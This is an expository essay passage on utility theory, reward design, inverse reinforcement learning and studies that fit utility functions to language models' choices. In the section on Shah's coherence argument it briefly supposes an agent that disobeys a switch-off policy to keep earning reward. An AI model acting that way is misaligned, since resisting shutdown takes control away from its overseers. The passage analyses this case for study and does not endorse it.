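The counter is a simple reward machine, which changes state as events occur and uses that state to set the reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares reward machines with 16 other ways of specifying an objective. One is linear temporal logic, in which the designer writes a formula such as "light at some point, and never again after that", and the agent maximises the probability that the formula comes true. Reward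 machines and linear temporal logic can each express some task that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general.

They also warn that many methods for learning a reward from people assume a Markovian reward. If such a method scored each of the robot's readings separately, no amount of human feedback could teach it the designer's goal.

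### Rewards now and later

Vidal asks whether it is better to take 100 actions without any reward to reach a state that gives a reward of 100, or to take 100 actions that each give a reward of 1. The two totals are equal. He settles such cases by discounting, which means multiplying later rewards by a shrinking factor. If an agent visits the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, its discounted reward is

$$\gamma^0 r(s_1) + \gamma^1 r(s_2) + \gamma^2 r(s_3) + \cdots$$

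where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the single late reward and the 100 small ones are worth

$$100 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 37 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{99} 0.99^k = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63$$

The agent should take the small rewards with any discount factor below 1, because every small reward arrives before the large one. If the late reward were bigger, the right choice would depend on the exact factor. With a factor of 0.99, a late reward of more than about 173 would be worth waiting for.

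Vidal discounts future rewards because no agent is likely to live forever. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down after each step, it survives k steps with probability 0.99ᵏ. Its expected total reward then equals the discounted sum for a robot that never breaks down.

Even with discounting, a reward based on the light reading alone fails, because 01 beats 11 only if r(0) exceeds r(1), while 10 beats 00 only if r(1) exceeds r(0). Discounting also makes the counter's rewards treat 10 and 01 differently, although the designer likes them equally. With a factor of 0.9, 10 is worth 1 and 01 is worth only 0.9. The designer can restore the tie by including the step number in the state and dividing the rewards for the second reading by 0.9.

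Vidal's use of the word "utility" also changes at this point. He first uses u(s) for how much an agent likes the state s. In a Markov decision process the reward r(s) takes over that role, and u(s) becomes

$$u(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, u(s')$$

This is the reward for being in s plus the discounted utility the agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible. In his four-state example, only one state gives a reward, but the other three have positive utility because they lead to it. The new u(s) therefore depends on how the world works as well as on what the agent wants. If a bridge collapses, the near bank of the river loses utility for a delivery robot even though the robot's goals have not changed.

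### When a reward can express a goal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it.

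They start with preferences between lotteries over histories. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, the histories it can expect from the first are always better than those it can expect from the second. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. The reward for a step t that follows the history h can then be the change in utility:

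$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where h · t is the history h with t added at the end. When the agent adds up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. For the light robot, the first bright reading raises utility from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it to 0 again, so the formula produces the counter's rewards of 1 and −1.

On this reading the reward hypothesis is trivially true for any agent that satisfies the axioms. But the reward may depend on everything that has ever happened to the agent, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a reward can depend on the latest experience alone, and find that this takes a fifth axiom. Suppose A and B are two lotteries over what happens next, and t is a step that comes before either of them. The axiom requires that putting t first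 multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

They state this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. For example, suppose γ(t) is 1, and a fair coin decides whether the agent gets A or B. The agent must be indifferent between a lottery where t comes first only if the coin selects A and one where t comes first only if it selects B.

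If preferences satisfy all five axioms, and only then, some utility function that represents them has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

The reward r(t) now depends only on the step itself. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so the result covers goals with a fixed discount, goals without one, and tasks that end.

The light robot violates the fifth axiom. Let A be one bright reading and B one dark reading, so u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. If a bright reading comes first, the sequences are 11 and 10, with utilities 0 and 1, so

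$$0 - 1 = \gamma(1)\,(1 - 0)$$

and the factor would have to be −1. If a dark reading comes first, the factor is 1. A dark reading thus leaves the robot's preferences about the future as they were, while a bright one reverses them. The axiom lets past events weaken a preference but not reverse it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh have a similar axiom, which allows any positive factor, including those above 1.

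More ordinary problems can resemble the light robot's. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants a high average total but dislikes variance, a measure of how widely the total varies. If it always chooses 1, the total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, the total is always 1. Choosing the opposite is better when the agent's objective subtracts more than 2 units of reward for each unit of variance, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward.

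Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to the fifth axiom and say that adding to the state overcomes it. Memory does let a reward produce the best behaviour in this example, but an agent that dislikes variance also breaks independence, and a larger state would not fix that. Suppose the agent values a gamble at its average reward minus three times the variance. It prefers a certain reward of 1 to a certain 0, but it values a 10% chance of 1 at 0.1 − 3 × 0.09 = −0.17, so it would rather have a certain 0 than take the gamble.

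Other goals cannot even be expressed as preferences over histories, because they concern things that never happen. Suppose a designer wants a robot that would switch off the lamp in the cellar if it ever went there, and the robot never goes there. A robot that would leave the lamp on has the same history, so preferences over histories cannot favour either robot. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption, but they allow for goals held by a designer who observes more than the agent does. The light robot's designer could count the sightings of light and send the rewards, although on a long trip the robot would need its own count to choose well.

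### Whether every agent maximises something

Vidal claims that utility functions can describe the behaviour of almost every agent. If the functions cover histories, this is true of every agent, for a reason that makes the claim empty. Take any policy π that never chooses at random, and let

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

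An agent that follows π always gets 1, the highest utility available, so it maximises u. The same argument applies to a broken robot that drives in circles until its battery is flat, and to the job candidate who paid a dean 60 dollars in three swaps and ended up with his original contract, because u can give 1 to the history in which he does that. A money pump can show that someone has circular preferences over jobs, but not that he has no utility function over histories.

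Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses a similar function, which gives 1 for each step that follows the policy. If the agent can affect how long it runs, that function can favour breaking the policy. For example, if the policy is to switch off, an agent that disobeys once could go on to score 1 on each of many more steps. Giving a single number to the whole history avoids the problem.

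Shah is replying to the argument that a very intelligent AI agent will avoid choices that are certain to leave it worse off, so it will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. He answers that the danger comes from agents that pursue goals, and that looking like a maximiser does not mean an agent pursues goals, since every policy looks like it maximises some utility function. He leaves open a separate argument, that people are likely to build agents with goals.

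The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still places limits on preferences, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. But as Shah explains, an observer who knows only which history an agent produced has no lotteries to examine. The only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and the observer can satisfy it by ranking the actual history above the others. The Allais choices, by contrast, conflict with expected utility because the experimenter fixes the probabilities and counts only money as an outcome.

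The claim that an agent maximises utility therefore depends on what the function covers. Vidal's definition, the narrowest choice, assigns one number to each reading. Suppose the robot switches its lamp on for the first reading and off for the second. If u(1) is greater than u(0), it should have kept the lamp on both times, and if u(0) is greater, it should have kept the lamp off both times. If they are equal, the function permits any behaviour. So a function over readings either contradicts what this robot does or predicts nothing, while a function over all histories can fit any robot.

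A function of the number of bright readings lies between these extremes. On a trip with ten readings, the robot could face 1,023 situations, one for each possible record before each reading. With two actions available in each, it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies that never choose at random. A utility function that copies a policy needs an entry for every situation, and nobody can write an entry until they know what the robot does in that situation. A function of the number of bright readings has 11 entries and can be used to predict what the robot will do in situations nobody has observed. For example, if a passer-by turns on the lamp for the first reading, a robot that wants light exactly once should keep it off for the other nine.

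Changing the surroundings in this way can reveal how far a goal explains behaviour. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that someone connects to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns the air conditioner up, and the room gets colder still. The description "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicted the thermostat's behaviour only while the heater was attached. We would have much better grounds for saying that an agent had a goal if it noticed the change and turned the air conditioner off.

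Several replies to Shah accept his construction but deny that it settles much. The online essay *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* grants that the argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts (2021), the research group that published her essay, summarises her as arguing that coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit. The job candidate may be an example, since his preferences allow him to keep paying the dean, but he has a reason to change them if he would also like money for other things. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the same group agrees with Shah that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

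Another reply is that training would remove preferences for strange histories. If developers score an agent on its results, one that keeps trading in circles will score poorly, and training will change it. A defender of Shah's position imagines a class of teenagers who play a stock-market game only to make the prices show funny numbers. They give away money at every opportunity, and by their own standards they are doing well. An opponent answers that the teenagers will soon run out of money, and then players who want money will dominate the market.

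Both of them can be right because they are talking about different things. The teenagers' choices are coherent, and the market still works against them. But the pressure comes from the market's rules, or from what developers choose to score, and the axioms cover neither. The reply about training is probably a good reason to expect agents with goals wherever developers score results. But it is evidence about training, so its strength depends on how particular systems are trained, and Shah can accept it without giving up his claim about the theorem.

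### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer, from what an agent does, the reward it is maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a basic difficulty with it in 2000. If the reward is the same number c in every state, every policy earns

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots = \frac{c}{1 - \gamma}$$

so every policy is optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour in any environment, and no further observation can contradict it. Researchers have to exclude it by assumption, for example by looking for a reward under which the observed actions are clearly better than the alternatives.

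More data removes some ambiguities. Someone who sees the light robot switch on its lamp for the first reading can't tell whether it likes light or wants to see it exactly once, but can tell from what it does for the second reading. Choices between lotteries reveal the relative spacing of the utilities, as they did for Alice's evenings, but never the zero or the unit.

Data from new conditions can also distinguish rewards that look identical in ordinary use. Suppose one light robot earns 1 for the first bright reading and −1 for a second bright one. Another earns 1 only after both readings, if exactly one was bright. On a complete trip, the two robots get the same total for each of the four possible sequences. Now suppose the battery has a 20% chance of failing after the first reading. The first robot gets 1 for certain if it sees light straight away and then keeps the lamp off, but expects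 only 0.8 if it waits until the second reading. The second robot expects 0.8 either way, so only the first has a reason to switch the lamp on at once.

Mistakes make the problem harder. In the Boltzmann model of choice, β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If the cyclist's options are worth 8 and 7 and her β is 1, she packs her coat exactly as often as she would if they were worth 16 and 14 and her β were 1/2. The probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the utilities, so we can't tell from her choices whether she has stronger preferences or chooses more reliably. The same ambiguity arises when people compare pairs of answers to train a language model.

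Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the point more general in 2018. They treated behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of turning goals into actions, which may include systematic errors. When the light robot sees light exactly once, at least three pairings predict what it does:

- It wants to see light exactly once and chooses the best action.
- It wants anything except seeing light exactly once and always chooses the worst action.
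- It wants nothing and has a fixed habit of switching the lamp on once.

The first two pairings produce the same choice in every environment, so no experiment on the robot's choices can separate them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because turning the first pairing into the second takes only two minus signs. Most people would dismiss the second pairing at once because they assume that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they want, but they can't get that assumption from the robot's choices.

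Beliefs create a similar ambiguity. In one of Levine's examples, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets the probability α that the variable has the value 1 and watches where the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment A works only if the value is 1, treatment B works only if it is 0, and the agent switches from B to A when α reaches 0.4. If a and b are the cure rates it expects when each treatment suits the patient, and v_A and v_B are the values it places on the two kinds of cure, then

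$$0.4\, a\, v_A = 0.6\, b\, v_B$$

An agent that values all cures equally must believe that A is one and a half times as effective as B, for example with cure rates of 90% and 60%. But an agent that thinks A and B are equally effective would switch at the same point if it valued a cure by A one and a half times as much as a cure by B, perhaps because B has worse side effects.

An experimenter who already knows the agent's utilities can recover its beliefs with enough experiments of this kind. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep choosing well when someone changes parts of their environment or hides information from them. If the agent always chooses the best policy, its choices almost always determine exactly how the variables that affect its utility cause one another. If its policy is slightly worse, the error in the recovered model is at most roughly proportional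 to the shortfall. The proof works by finding one switching point after another, as in the example of the treatments.

A later result by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers agents that can pursue many goals with several stages. Such an agent's policy approximately determines the probabilities with which its actions lead from one state to another. For goals with n stages, the error in these probabilities is at most proportional to 1/√n, so making the goals four times as long halves this limit. The result holds even for agents that usually fail.

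These theorems do not show where or how an agent stores its model, and they are far from a practical test. The first one assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. It also assumes the experimenter can ask unlimited questions and see the exact probability of each action. Levine lists the number of experiments needed with ordinary samples as an open problem. He also says that if both the goal and the model are unknown, behaviour alone cannot reveal them, even in principle, without further assumptions.

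### Redescribing the two cash offers

The same problem arises for people with the two cash offers that Vidal reports. Most people prefer getting 10,000 dollars with an even chance of another 10,000 to getting 20,000 dollars with an even chance of having to give back 10,000.

Adding an outcome to the list makes this preference consistent with expected utility. Suppose having 10,000 dollars after handing back another 10,000 is worse than simply having 10,000, by an amount d. The expected utilities of the two offers are then

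$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(10{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(20{,}000) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(10{,}000) - d\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}u(20{,}000)$$

The first is higher whenever d is positive. The new function is a utility function over histories, like the light robot's, because it distinguishes two ways of reaching the same sum.

The redescription explains the majority's choice, but it would have explained any other result just as well. If most people had preferred the second offer, d would be negative, and if they had been indifferent, d would be zero. A theory that counts only final sums rules out two of the three results, so the experiment could refute it, and it did. The theory with d can rule out a result only after someone measures d in one choice and uses it to predict another.

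Suppose a woman's utility is proportional to money for these sums, and she is indifferent between the second offer and the first offer minus 1,000 dollars. The second offer is worse by d/2, so d is worth 2,000 dollars. Now suppose the chance of having to give the money back falls from 50% to 10%, and the first offer changes to match, with a 90% chance of the extra 10,000. If d is all that matters, the first offer should be worth only 200 dollars more to her than the second. If she would still give up 1,000 dollars to have the first offer, this version of the theory is wrong. Someone could make the theory fit her choices again by adding an outcome for the worry of possibly having to pay, but they would then have to measure another number before the theory predicted anything.

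Vidal describes the offers as mathematically identical and differing only in wording. Taken literally, though, the second offer gives the person 20,000 dollars and may then require them to hand half of it back. An experimenter could test whether this or the wording explains the preference by paying out only after the coin toss in both cases. If people still preferred the first offer, they could not be avoiding handing money back, and the list of outcomes would have to include the experimenter's wording. A utility function over outcomes defined that way could fit almost any set of answers. In any such experiment, including the preference tests given to language models, researchers choose the outcomes before they fit numbers to them.

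Vidal expects people to demand that programs which buy, sell or negotiate for them behave as they would, because they would find other decisions disagreeable. Suppose the woman in the example has such a program, and it can get her an extra 500 dollars with the second offer. If the program treats her dislike of handing money back as part of what she wants, it should choose the first offer, because she still values the second 500 dollars less. If it treats the dislike as an error, it should choose the second offer. Her choices between the offers are consistent with both interpretations, so the designer has to pick an interpretation on other grounds.

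## Language models tested for a utility function

To test a language model for a utility function, researchers first list outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences. For example, the model receives a kayak, the model becomes a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falls by 10%, or an asteroid devastates the Earth. They showed models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The question is about states of the world, as is Shoham and Leyton-Brown's definition of utility. A chatbot would never perceive most of the states listed.

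### Turning answers into numbers

The model may answer only "A" or "B". Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times. They then swapped the two options and asked ten more times, because some models tend to favour one letter. This gave them 20 answers for each pair of outcomes.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a random-utility model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the agent considers it. In the version they chose, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

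$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A program searches for the means and variances that best match the answers.

Suppose s is 1 for every pair, the kayak's mean is 0.5 above that of ten dollars, and the mean of ten dollars is 1 above that of the fry cook's job. The language model should then choose the kayak over the money 69% of the time, and the money over the job 84% of the time. The kayak's mean is 1.5 above the job's, so the model should choose the kayak over the job about 93% of the time, even if nobody has asked it to compare the two. Researchers therefore fit the utilities to some pairs and check the predictions against others they have set aside. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs. They concentrated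 on pairs of outcomes that had come up rarely and whose fitted means were close together.

A high score on the held-out pairs is good evidence that the model has a stable ranking. But the score only measures how often the model chose the outcome with the higher mean. Any numbers in the same order would give the same score, so it doesn't test the spacing between them.

The spacing between these utilities comes from how often the model changes its answer, whereas the spacing between von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities comes from choices between lotteries, so the two could differ. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that a curve of the form a ln N + b often fits a model's utilities for N units of something, such as lives saved in a particular country. If these were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the model would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of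 saving one or a hundred, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100. The model's choices between certain outcomes can't show whether it is indifferent between these options.

### Larger models have more consistent rankings

Mazeika and colleagues say they tested 23 models in their main experiment, although their appendix lists 33. The five commercial models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The others are freely downloadable Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

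Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more often made the same choice when the options changed places, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. These models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, less than 1% of all triples of outcomes were circular, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

The researchers also trained simple formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it read that outcome alone. In larger models these predictions were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities. The information behind the ranking therefore seems to be present before the model sees a second option.

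To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They inferred each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. For an expected-utility maximiser, the example lottery's utility should be halfway between those of 100 dollars and nothing. The average error was smaller in more capable models. The same was true for uncertain events whose probabilities the model had to supply itself. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be worth the average over the candidates who might win. These results are the study's best evidence that the spacing between fitted utilities is relevant to risky choices, but a model with small errors can still violate independence.

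The researchers also tested whether the models' utilities for states reflected what those states lead to. They wrote 20 short processes in which a starting state, such as working hard, leads with some probability to a good or bad final state, such as a promotion. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting states were closer to what the final states and the probabilities implied. This is Vidal's second sense of "utility", in which a state is valuable partly for the rewards it leads to. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made a promotion less likely. The models may therefore have relied more on prior information about jobs than on the probabilities they were given.

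Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. The ranking therefore carries over to some extent from lettered choices to free text. But naming a painting is still a choice between described outcomes, and the answer has no consequences.

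Some of the rankings were disturbing. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and may drive their decisions, and that developers should therefore try to change the utilities themselves.

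### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

An agent that maximises a utility function should also act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models their preferred outcomes as prizes for good work.

They first fitted utilities for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes came from four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on the held-out pairs. Accuracy ranged from 88.9%, for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B on policies, to 100%, for MiMo V2.5 Pro on religions.

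Some of these predictions were easy because the number saved also varied in the first three domains, and the models almost always preferred to save more people within any one group. Average accuracy was 98.6% for religions, where the number went up to 1,000, and 92.1% for policies, which involve no such numbers. The policy figure is probably the better guide to how consistently the models rank different kinds of things.

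Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that it was entering a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had to write an essay, a grant proposal abstract or a technical incident report, or translate a Chinese passage into English. Each comparison used two entries by the same model for the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcomes were at stake.

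The entries with the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, these entries should have won clearly more than half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons.

| First entry | Second entry | First entry won | Combinations with a reliable advantage for the first |
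|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Told to make every effort | Same prize, no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The lower rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could notice the improvement. A larger difference in utility between the two prizes didn't reliably raise the win rate either. The tenth of comparisons with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate didn't rise steadily from the smallest differences to the largest. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

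Urging language models to try harder improved their writing a lot. The judges' tendency to prefer longer texts may explain part of this, since the instruction made incident reports about 66 words longer on average. But the longer reports also proposed more concrete follow-up actions, so the ordinary ones had left room for improvement. This counts against defending the fitted utilities by suggesting that effort has no disutility for a language model. If it had none, a maximiser would write its best essay for either prize, because saving one person is better than saving nobody. The two essays would then be equally good, but urging the model to try harder would not help.

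A utility maximiser might do better by losing when the prize is an outcome it would rather prevent. Several of the models ranked a total ban on abortion last among the policies, and a model that preferred no new policy to the ban should write badly when a win would bring the ban about. The fitted utilities can't be used to identify such outcomes because their zero is arbitrary. Kimi K2.5's utility of −2.27 for saving one Christian means only that this outcome ranks below the average in its domain. Still, prizes that a model would rather prevent should have widened the difference in writing quality for policies, but Zhou and Ackerman found no domain in which wins reliably increased with the difference in utility.

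The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries beat those written for a competition without a prize only 40.5% of the time, so describing a prize can affect the writing. But the models may have been trained to react this way to harmful content, whether or not they believed in the prize.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive. Their result is strong evidence about effort on writing tasks and weaker evidence about other conduct. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. Advice and refusals are choices between options, so a ranking may influence what a model picks without influencing how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman left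 out the most advanced models because of the cost, and acknowledge that future models may behave differently.

### Testing the axioms directly

A model's fitted ranking can look good even if the model violates some of the axioms, so Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms separately. The models tested included Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. They ran some models with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

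In the completeness test, the model answered each question twice, with the options in a different order each time, and passed if it chose the same option both times. One question was whether it would rather have 100 dollars today or 105 tomorrow. In the transitivity test, the model chose between the options in every pair from a set of three, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and letting someone die, and staying silent and letting someone die.

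In the continuity test, the model chose between 20 dollars for certain and a lottery that paid 30 dollars with probability p and 10 dollars otherwise. To pass, it had to switch to the lottery once and stay with it as p rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. The independence test was whether the model kept its preference between two options when each had the same chance of being replaced by a third.

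Thinking models complied with the axioms more often than non-thinking models. Tak and colleagues found that non-thinking models often failed even basic requirements, and they call using such models in economic or game-theoretic settings "fundamentally ungrounded."

The continuity and independence results are limited evidence about the models' preferences, because the questions told the model to maximise its monetary gain. To follow that instruction, a model only has to work out that the lottery is better when p is above 50%. Writing out the calculation would help it do this even if it had no preferences of its own. Tak and colleagues gave the instruction because they needed to know in advance which option the model should rank first.

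Their example for independence is also easy. It compares a 67% chance of $30 with a 67% chance of $20, where both options pay $10 otherwise. Someone who gives the common answers to Allais's two choices would pass, since the first option is never worse than the second.

Other experiments left the goal open. Tak and colleagues offered models a certain sum or a gamble, and fitted a utility curve for money of the form

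$$u(x) = x^{\rho}$$

When ρ is 1, utility is proportional to money, so an even chance of 100 dollars is worth 50 dollars. When ρ is 1/2, the same gamble is worth 25. Thinking models typically had a ρ close to 1, so they chose whichever option had the higher average payout. Without thinking, many models' choices hardly depended on the payouts.

Some of the thinking models' behaviour was inconsistent with maximising utility. Tak and colleagues asked for the highest price a model would pay for an object such as a mug, and the lowest price at which it would sell the same object. On average, the buying price was higher, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern. An agent that would buy a mug for 8 dollars and sell it for 6 loses 2 dollars every time a trader sells it the mug and buys it back.

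Most models also strongly preferred betting on red from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to betting on red from an urn with an unknown mixture. This resembles Ellsberg's pattern, but it doesn't violate the sure-thing principle by itself. A model that assigned red a probability below one half in the unknown urn would make the same choice. To rule that out, an experimenter would also have to offer a choice between the two urns for a bet on black.

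### Reading utilities from a model's scores

Economists have to infer a person's utilities from choices, but they can look inside some language models. At each step, a model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, and the scores determine the probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j / \tau)}$$

Here u_i is the logit of option i, and τ is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the choice more random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random-utility model with the logits as utilities. It has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, with 1/τ in place of β.

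The formula alone doesn't show that a model prefers anything. A model that completes "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a high logit, but nobody would call that a preference for Paris. Buchanan and Foster therefore checked whether the logits behave as utilities should. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. For the five commercial models, the logits were mostly hidden, so the researchers generally estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

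Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. All of them also passed a continuity test, in which one portfolio gradually improved until the model preferred it to another. The table shows three measures on which the models differed. The first is 1 for a model that is equally likely to choose either of two letters that label the same portfolio, and 0 for one that always chooses the same letter. The second is the share of triples in which the third preference agreed with the first two. The third is 1 for a model if adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. This measures independence from irrelevant options, which differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. The last column is an estimate of risk aversion.

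| Model | Same portfolio under both letters | Transitivity | Worse third portfolio added | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
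| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The transitivity scores support a stable ranking, but the third measure suggests that the strength of a preference is much less stable. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 is what a model would get if adding the extra portfolio changed its odds of choosing one of the original two over the other by a factor of about 15.

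To estimate risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation d, both in per cent, is

$$V = m - c\,(m^2 + d^2)$$

where a higher c means more aversion to risk. This is the expected value of the utility function u(x) = x − cx², where x is the return. Suppose a risky portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one has 6% and 10%. For GPT-4o, with c at 0.007, the risky portfolio is worth 3 and the safer one about 5.0. For GPT-4o mini, with c at 0.004, they are worth 6 and about 5.5. Someone who replaced GPT-4o with the smaller version to save money could therefore get a different portfolio. The formula can only be an approximation, because the utility function eventually slopes downwards. With Ministral's c, a return above about 45% would make the investor worse off.

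All twelve models were risk-averse, while Tak and colleagues' thinking models were close to risk-neutral. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. Thinking may explain the difference, but so may the questions, since one study gave the probability of each payout and the other gave a standard deviation. Neither result can be treated as Qwen3-8B's single utility function until someone asks it the same questions with and without thinking.

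### Order, wording and version

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that a model may give the same letter whichever way round the options are, in which case it seems to be choosing a letter rather than an option. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model expresses indifference this way when it may answer only "A" or "B". They found that GPT-4o tended to choose "A" in these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Treating such cases as ties made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

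Buchanan and Foster's first measure supports this reply. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, the models had no reason to prefer either letter, yet most of them nearly always chose the same one. But this habit can also hide a weak preference. Suppose labeling an option A adds 2 to its logit, and the model's real preference for x over y adds 0.5 to x's. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses x 92% of the time when x is A, but only 18% of the time when x is B. The average is 55%, compared with 62% without the letter's influence. At a temperature of zero, which Zhou and Ackerman used to fit their utilities, the model would choose A both times and the pair would count as a tie. Comparisons with other outcomes might still reveal the difference.

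Averaging the logits instead of the answers avoids this problem. The difference between x and y is 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other, so the average is 0.5. Buchanan and Foster use this correction where they can see the logits.

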